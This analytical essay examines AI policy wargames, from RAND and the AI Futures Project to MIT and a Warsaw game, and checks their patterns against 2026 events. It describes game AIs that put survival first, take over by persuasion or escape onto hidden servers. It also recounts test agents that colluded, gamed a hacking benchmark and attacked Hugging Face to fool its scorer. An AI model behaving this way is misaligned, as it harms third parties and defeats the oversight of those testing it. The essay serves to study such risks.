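| MIT's Crisis 2030 | American, European and Russian governments, Western companies | Executives and former Western officials took part |
| The Warsaw game | Governments, AI and food companies, funders, media, animal advocates | Yes for the advocates, probably not for governments or AI companies |

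### Playing a rogue AI

The AI Futures Project's games start from *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. In it, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building AI, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. In the games, AI improves at the same pace while the players decide how everyone responds.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (Adler, 2025) describes an afternoon at one of these games. About a dozen people sat around a table and played roles that included a president, a White House chief of staff and the whole AI safety community, which one man represented. The organisers expected players to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Some of the group's other games have lasted more than six hours.

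Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. Players in the group's other games have also drawn the AI's goals at random, from a set that includes harmful goals, harmless goals and mixtures of the two.

Rolling dice for the AI's goals helps its player adopt the role. Nobody knows what a superhuman AI would want, so a player left to decide might choose whatever he fears most or whatever makes the game exciting. But the organisers set the odds of each result, and this affects how often humanity loses. Suppose an AI with harmful goals takes over in three-quarters of games and an AI with harmless goals never does. Humanity then loses half of all games if harmful goals have a two-thirds chance of coming up, but only a quarter if they have a one-third chance.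 The players could behave exactly the same way in both cases, so a count of lost games would partly measure the organisers' opinion of how hard it is to give an AI good values.

Portraying a superintelligence accurately is a harder problem. Adler, who played one, admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. RAND's Red players of the 1960s could at least have asked a specialist on the Soviet Union, but no specialist has experience with a superintelligence.

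Players have more guidance on how to play the AI when it is supposed to obey its developer. In one game, the AI's goals included following its developer's rules, so the players consulted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it then mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's instructions. Anyone can check this part of the portrayal against the Model Spec, although a real model may not follow it perfectly.

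A human player cannot think of everything a superintelligence would, so much of the AI's power has to come from the organisers' rulings. If the AI's player announces that it has persuaded a general to help it, the organisers have to decide whether that is believable. One participant thought that the game master's quick, improvised rulings limited how accurately the game could respond to inventive plans. Another had seen AIs effectively take over the world by persuasion early in a game, but was unsure that real AIs would be so persuasive.

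A game in Washington depended even more on such judgements. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by one of the players, the room was full of well-known AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players took a few months to shut AI down across the world by unplugging all the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by a method none of them would ever think of.

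The players may have been right, but they did not play out this defeat. Anyone who arrived believing that a single escaped superintelligence is fatal would have reached the same verdict almost regardless of what happened in the earlier rounds. The decision to unplug the servers is more informative because players made it during the game. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment for safety, and the unmistakable warning in Washington may explain the difference. But a real president would also hear from the companies, hospitals and voters who relied on those servers, and a game can easily leave them out.

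### Governments wiser than the real ones

A participant in two of the group's games described what happened when the organisers changed one government. In the first game, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humans won easily.

In the second, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It would accept neither a catastrophe for humanity nor American dominance of AI. The other players, except the AI, were supposed to act roughly as they expected the real actors to act. This time the AIs won easily.

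The participant thought bargaining power explained the difference. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. Without a deal, it would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even if China led on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover.

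Neither game is a forecast, because each result depends on a government that the players did not expect to exist. Suppose humans would win 90% of games with a worried and competent American government and 10% of games without one. If there is a 5% chance that the real government will be like that, the overall chance of a human win is

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14.$$

Playing the altered game many times would improve the estimate of the 90% but not the estimate of the 5%, which has to come from knowledge of American politics.

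RAND did something similar in 1956, when it let the American team follow any strategy but required its opponents to be realistic. This is a sensible way to test a policy, but the players in all the roles that the organisers have not altered must act realistically. If the players made the American government and the leading company more stubborn than the real ones, China's position was better than it appeared in the game. Smaller roles matter too. China could not persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support its counterproposal, because such countries were afraid to oppose the United States. That decision was a guess unless the person who made it knew Brazilian foreign policy.

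Even if organisers tell a player that China is competent, the player still has to find the competent moves. One of the organisers thought that China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier, and wanted to try the game again. China also had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. The AI in this game was very power-seeking, within some ethical limits, so China might have done better against a less power-seeking one. Running both variants several times with the same AI goals would help to separate these explanations.

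The group has since publicly endorsed a plan like the one that succeeded. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group was advocating a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Organisers who favour a pause might be a little too generous in judging whether one would work, even if they try to be fair. They could check by asking a sceptic of pauses to judge some of the games.

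### RAND's Principals Committee

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of exercises for policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The exercises last two hours, require no preparation and usually have ten to sixteen participants. In many, participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants discuss a crisis and recommend a response, then learn how the crisis has developed and discuss it again.

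*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAND asks participants for "light roleplay", which is almost the opposite of predicted strategy. Participants represent the interests and responsibilities of their position, but they are not bound by these or by the example of anyone who has held it.

The instruction suits RAND's purpose, which Rich Girven, one of the researchers, describes as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND wants to know what information, capabilities and plans officials would need. When Girven wrote, the team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours.

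Another report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a scenario about an AGI race, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers one about an engineered virus. RAND Europe helped take the format abroad. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials acted as Cabinet members.

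| Report | Exercises | Crisis | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predd and colleagues | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has AGI and asks for government support. | Ways to check technical claims and to work with AI companies |
| Smith and colleagues | 4, with 50 participants | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be responsible. | Rapid analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a plan |
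| Shenk and colleagues | 10, with 119 participants | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. States and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Shamir and colleagues | 3, with 15 to 20 participants each | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. A rival then releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which is harder to monitor. | Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and independent tests of AI models |

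The four Robot Insurgency groups differed widely in seniority. One consisted of three current or former principals and eight current or former government staff. Another had no principals, and nine of its twelve members were junior analysts. Yet all four groups discussed who was behind the attack, tried to shut down infected systems and thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI.

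The scenario prompted some of this agreement, which makes it less impressive. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and invited participants to consider who it was, so it is not surprising that every group wanted a better way to find out. The points that only some groups raised may be more useful. Participants in one exercise noticed that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they needed to organise a response. Planners can act on that idea even if the participant who raised it did not behave as a real secretary of defense would.

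In Two Moonshots, participants' own beliefs influenced their advice. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though this would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

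RAND's instructions allowed all this, but it makes the exercises a poor guide to what a real committee would recommend. Pauly's argument for elite players applies to participants who might return to high office, since they would take their beliefs with them, but not to the analysts who made up about two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency participants. A president also chooses the real committee's members, often because they share the president's outlook, so a group of analysts and former officials from several administrations probably holds a wider range of opinions about China than any real committee.

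The European participants were officials playing their political superiors. Before responding, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Real ministers might do the same, but the officials may also have fallen back on a question they deal with at work, as *Wargame Pathologies* would predict of people playing above their usual level. They recognised that acting against the AI developer, which the state had publicly backed, would mean admitting a failure. An official in a two-hour exercise can make that admission much more easily than a real minister, whose career it could end.

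### When nobody plays China or the companies

In RAND's exercises, only one group makes decisions. China, the AI companies and the AI itself appear only in the scenario, so by Schelling's standard the exercises are closer to structured discussions than to games.

The Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI and suggested setting up a private channel to Beijing before any crisis. The exercise had no Chinese team to refuse, ask for something in return, or suspect that the United States had built the AI. In RAND's European crisis games, Blue and Red repeatedly read conciliatory notes as signs of weakness. An American group playing without an opponent cannot find out that its message could be misunderstood in this way.

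The absence of companies from the exercises matters just as much. Shamir and colleagues report that governments in the European exercises relied on the developer's own account of its model's risks, which might be biased. They suggest that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain more information, but the exercises could not test this because nobody played the developer. A team of company managers might have handed over all the information, threatened to move abroad or released just enough to look cooperative. Similarly, the Robot Insurgency participants' plans for analysing AI systems and shutting down robots depended on companies that could not respond.

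Leaving these actors out avoids bad portrayals by players. If the only available people know little about Beijing, a team playing China might add more confusion than information. But without one, the scenario's writer decides what China wants, and every group that uses the scenario gets the same version. In Two Moonshots, six groups faced the same Chinese programme. Six teams playing China would have made different mistakes, and their disagreement would at least have shown the researchers that nobody was sure what China would do.

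RAND has also run exercises in which players acted as business and civil society leaders. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) summarises a RAND report on them. If a group in these roles met a group playing a Principals Committee in the same exercise, each could find out whether the other would go along with its plans.

### A team for companies in Crisis 2030

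In 2025 MIT ran a game in which companies could respond to governments. It was about a renewed confrontation over Ukraine in 2030, not AI development. MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes two days of play by four teams, three representing the American, Russian and European governments and one representing American and European companies.

*Corporations in the Crosshairs* (Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul, 2026) reports that the 29 players included senior business executives, retired generals and admirals, former American and European officials, and scholars. Cyber and physical attacks on companies' property led to escalation, although some strategists had argued that such attacks were less provocative than attacks on military and government targets. Business leaders could give governments vital information and help organise other companies, but might also put commercial interests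 ahead of national ones.

One game is enough to show that players can escalate after an attack on a company, but it provides almost no information about how often they would. How to interpret the conflict between commercial and national interests depends on who played the companies. Executives would have brought a real executive's priorities, as Bundy had brought a real adviser's, while retired generals would have brought their own ideas about business.

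Each team was also supposed to advance its political, commercial and military interests, so a company team that put its business first may have been following its role. The organisers could test this by leaving the companies' aims out of the briefing and seeing whether executives still put business first. The Russian team is harder to improve, because organisers can recruit former American and European officials but are unlikely to get Russian ones.

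### Animal-welfare leaders as governments

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a game adapted from one by the AI Futures Project. The organisers assigned roles according to players' expertise. The roles included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, the media and animal advocates. The game lasted three hours and had four rounds.

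The scenario began in January 2029, under a Vance administration. China was introducing an AI-enabled system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

The players' preferences were unusually clear, since all of them worked to improve the lives of animals. If they had simply played themselves, we would expect their governments to protect animals. Instead, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, in the first round. It also withdrew or froze the non-profit status of some animal groups. China won praise in Africa for its cheap and reliable supply of chicken. When war or rising prices threatened, governments put food security ahead of animal welfare.

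These moves went against what the players wanted, which is evidence that they adopted their roles. But players' fears can affect a portrayal as much as their hopes can. People who have spent years campaigning against governments and meat companies may expect them to be more hostile than they are. The early ban on cultivated meat could therefore have been either realistic or an exaggeration of how an American government would act.

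The players' interests probably affected which events took place. AI company employees who sympathised with animals became rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. Vegan employees at one company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, which few other groups playing an AI company would have thought of. The strike worked briefly, but once the company had AGI it could replace the strikers, and the government ordered their dismissal.

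Even so, the race between the United States and China dominated the game. A brief agreement to pause AI collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to war. The organisers later wished they had made players spend more of their moves on animals. Their earlier runs had also ended in escalation between the two countries, possibly because the organisers had adapted all their games from an exercise about an American–Chinese race.

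The players knew the advocates' role best, and the advocates did badly. Mass campaigns against the Chinese system had little effect on consumers in Africa, and events moved too fast for public pressure to build. This is a useful warning about strategies that take years to work. But how badly the advocates did also depended on how harshly their colleagues played the governments, so playing the advocates accurately was not enough to make the result accurate.

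The organisers asked players afterwards what had felt realistic, and warned that the game was not a prediction. Their answers cannot show whether the players were too pessimistic, because a pessimist will find a hostile government realistic. Running the same scenario with people who have worked in agriculture ministries or the meat industry would be more informative. If those playing the American government also banned cultivated meat in the first round, the campaigners' fears would be a much less likely explanation for the ban.

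## What AI companies, states and AI systems can do that Cold War governments could not

RAND's Red teams often misjudged Soviet leaders, but they knew what a government was and could read about how governments had behaved in earlier crises. In an AI development game, one player may represent an AI system, something no person has experience of being, and another may represent a company whose products change several times a year. These differences mostly make portrayals less accurate or the rules less realistic, and few of them stop a willing player from adopting a role.

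### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

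The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's makers had unintentionally included tasks that nobody could solve this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. But the agents all installed software from the same store, and some with impossible tasks noticed the others' activity there. On 8 July one agent began using the store as a message board, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part.

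*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an investigator's short summary of the report, describes how the agents found a universal cheat within four hours by working out how the test generated its flags. That would have been enough to pass, but the agents had read the paper describing the test and mistakenly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This seems to have been the main reason about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it went beyond their assigned task.

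The agents also organised themselves. One with a large computing budget directed much of the research into cheating and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, to trigger a trap that would reveal information about the scorer to the others. A few showed restraint. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noted that another agent, which had found login details for Hugging Face and designed a malicious upload, vetoed a plan to trick people.

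In the AI Futures Project's games, a player who rolled a harmless goal for the AI, such as passing a test, would probably not think of attacking another company, let alone because of a mistake about how the test was marked. A player who rolled a harmful goal might play a conspirator against humanity, but Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Both players would have portrayed these agents wrongly, even though they adopted the roles they rolled.

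A single player also cannot easily represent many AI agents that disagree with each other. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the message board. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have joined in if they had found it. Several people could share the AI's role, and only some of them could be given an impossible task, so that they might disagree about what to do.

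The rules need changing too. In Intelligence Rising, teams control their AI until they build the most advanced kind. OpenAI's agents attacked another company well before that stage, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. In an AI game, a committee could introduce misbehaving agents, as one introduced famines and riots in the RAND social scientists' game. The committee could draw on real incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies.

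Designers still have reason not to base every AI role on this incident. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI called "highly persistent", so its behaviour may have been unusual. METR could not question that model and had to rely on other AI models to read most of the transcripts. One of those models failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. An organiser who uses a language model to judge an AI team's moves may get a similarly lenient answer.

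### Investors, staff and courts

A company's leaders depend on people who can sell their shares, resign, cancel a contract or sue. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

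Two lawsuits followed in November. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

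On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the sale at about $81 billion, at $83 a share. Within a week the price had fallen below $83 (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). Anthropic's managers now have to consider how the stock market would see a decision to delay a model.

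Few AI games assign a team to play these people. In Intelligence Rising, for example, nobody on a company's staff resigns unless a player or the facilitator thinks of it. A player can take on the role of chief executive wholeheartedly and still face little of the pressure on a real one. This is mainly a fault in the rules, and its effect on the results is hard to predict, because investors who want growth might push a company to deploy sooner than players would, while staff and judges might hold it back. It is also unclear whether the resignations and lawsuits of 2026 changed any company's decision about a model.

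Cold War games had a similar fault. The SIGMA players underestimated Congress and public opinion, which constrain a president much as shareholders and staff constrain a company. But a company's constraints can change between games. A briefing sheet for Anthropic written in October 2026 would have been wrong about its owners by December. Organisers can update the sheet, and could also assign players to represent investors and employees, as Armstrong did when he put representatives of other groups on the board of his drug company.

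### A hundredfold change in one round

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

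The effect on a game depends on how much time each round represents:

| Length of a round | Growth if time horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months, roughly the trend from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |

If the current rate continued through one two-year round of Intelligence Rising, models would go from 27-hour tasks to roughly 2,700-hour tasks, more than a working year, while a government took two actions. The AI Futures Project's rounds of a few months suit this pace much better. But nobody knows whether the rate will last, and a designer who used the slower trend would produce a very different game.

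Cold War weapons also improved quickly. The first hydrogen device, which the United States tested in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima seven years earlier. But each of RAND's European games covered a single crisis, so players could treat the available types of weapon as fixed.

Rapid change also makes it harder to portray AI companies accurately, because what players know about the technology soon goes out of date, even if they are specialists. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close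 to her January forecast, but it was measured on harder tasks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

The people who run the AI Futures Project's games were surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research about five months ahead of the schedule in their *AI 2027* scenario, and called this "very unexpected". They now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. If the games' designers have to change their forecasts this much within a few months, players who come for an afternoon can hardly know what a company will be able to do in the third round.

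Time horizons can also make AI seem more capable at work than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and that its human completion times come from people with little prior knowledge of the project. Most real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

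Game designers therefore have to decide which measure should determine what teams can do. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 equals about a year and a half of progress. If designers base a company team's abilities on a benchmark, the team might automate its research one or more rounds before a real company could, giving its rivals reasons to panic that real rivals would not have.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

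The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly used a model that the public had never seen. Companies test their strongest models internally before releasing them and keep many of the results secret. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the key evidence for its conclusions because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

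Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI speeds up research also differed from its private one. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so it was not simply hiding a larger number. Still, someone who prepared for a game by reading the public report would have been too confident in the public estimate.

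This secrecy affects some roles more than others. Someone playing an Anthropic executive needs to know what the company's unreleased models can do, but someone playing a senator may be more realistic without knowing, because a real senator may also have read only the public report. Giving every player the same briefing therefore removes a real difference between companies and governments. Organisers could give each company team a private briefing on its own models, but they would have to guess its contents.

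The gap between companies' internal models and public ones may be small. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) covers four companies that shared what they said were their best internal models. METR judged that none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, so the public was at most a few months behind these four companies. But at the current rate, time horizons nearly double in three months, so even a lag that short could matter a great deal in a close race.

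Cold War governments also had to deal with secret capabilities. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was behind. But the United States government knew what weapons it had. In an AI race, a government may not know what companies on its own territory have built. A game that lets the American team see everything its companies are doing leaves out this problem.

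### What AI players know that Red teams did not

Despite these difficulties, players may portray AI companies better than American players portrayed the Soviet leadership. Cold War players had almost no record of nuclear use to study. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, when no other country had any, and two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war. AI companies release models several times a year, and players can study how the companies made those release decisions.

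Many players also work in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included an expert or someone training to become one. Players can read companies' safety policies and the rules they publish for their models' behaviour, and organisers can invite former employees. RAND could recruit diplomats who had lived in Moscow, but it could not recruit people who had just resigned from the Soviet leadership for its Red team.

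Researchers can sometimes study even AI systems more directly than analysts could study Soviet leaders. METR had about a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident, while RAND's specialists had no comparable record of Soviet leaders thinking through a crisis. The transcripts show what the agents mistakenly believed the scorer would do, so a game designer can write a role around that belief instead of guessing at the motive.

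These sources have weaknesses. A company may not follow its published policies, and former employees who left in protest may remember the company at its worst. A mix of current and former staff would probably portray it better than either group alone. The advantage also applies mainly to American companies. Western players have much less access to Chinese leaders, and there are no transcripts from a superintelligence for players to study.

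### Four game outcomes and the record so far

If players portray companies and governments well, the patterns in their games should eventually appear in the real world. Four patterns from Intelligence Rising are specific enough to compare with events up to early December 2026: teams did not delay deployment for safety, teams stole AI secrets, companies sided with their home states, and governments reacted late.

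Anthropic's conduct in autumn 2026 fits the first pattern fairly well. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and four days later the company released Claude Fable 5.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low, so releasing models was not necessarily reckless. Amodei may also have wanted everyone to slow down together without wanting Anthropic to stop alone.

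Companies have also held models back. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved, as quoted by readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. It also published a post about a temporary slowdown.

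These cases show that companies sometimes delay for safety. This is consistent with the games, since teams in Intelligence Rising also sometimes paused at earlier stages. The most striking result of the 43 games is that no team delayed once it had the most advanced AI in the game. That result remains untested because no real company has yet said that it has such a system.

AI secrets have been stolen. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In the games, theft also included copying the trained model itself, which is much more valuable than an engineer's documents. The strongest counterevidence is that some companies give such models away. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, so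 rivals had no need to steal it.

We can't compare how often theft happens in games and in reality, because a game's facilitator knows about every attempt, while a successful real theft may never be discovered. The best-documented break-in of 2026 was also unusual because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from any company or state.

The evidence on companies and their home states is mixed, even for one company over a few days. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Yet Claude was reportedly running in the targeting system that American forces used against Iran from 28 February (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon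 during the dispute.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had seen something similar in their games, where American companies and leaders often disagreed about autonomous weapons but then struck a deal over policy or resources. In reality, one company made a deal and the other went to court, which is harder to do in a game without judges. Anthropic's refusal shows that knowing a company's national bloc does little to predict whether it will do what its government wants. But Anthropic did not side with China, so its refusal is not evidence that companies will abandon their home states.

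Governments have mostly reacted late. By 4 December, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). California's lawsuit came four months after the attack. The best counterexample is the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

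The European law was in place before the attack but may not apply to it. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers the kind of testing that led to the attack. If they are right, the European case resembles another pattern from the games, in which governments acted before a crisis but their policies soon became irrelevant.

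### Why a match proves little

Three of the four patterns have appeared in reality at least in part. This is not very impressive, because people could have expected them without playing the games. Designers and players already knew that companies compete, spies steal technology and companies have to obey their own countries' laws. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention how slowly governments regulated cars and social media, and wrote their game's rules with this in mind. When governments reacted late in both the game and reality, the match mainly showed that the designers had read history correctly.

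Such a match should change our minds only a little. Suppose a pattern has a 90% chance of appearing in both the games and reality if players portray companies and governments accurately, and an 80% chance if they just act out familiar trends. Someone who initially considered these explanations equally likely should give accurate portrayal a 53% chance after seeing one match. Four independent matches would raise this to only 62%, and these four patterns are not independent, because a race between companies encourages both theft and haste.

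Players who act out familiar trends can be accurate while those trends continue. A player who has read that AI companies release models quickly will usually be right about the next release. But people want to learn from AI games what companies would do in situations nobody has faced, such as owning a system that might take over the world. Being right about ordinary releases is weak evidence that a player would be right about those situations.

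Earlier games would be a better test. The first of the 43 took place in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the race between AI companies obvious. If facilitators filled in forms for some of those early games, independent raters could list every major development recorded in them and check which ones later happened and which did not. The raters would also need to compare the results with forecasts that people made at the time without playing a game.

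Surprises are also more informative than familiar trends. None of the twelve recurring patterns from Intelligence Rising involves AI systems organising themselves and attacking another company before anyone has built the most advanced AI. Players could not easily have produced such an attack, because the rules gave those systems no moves of their own.
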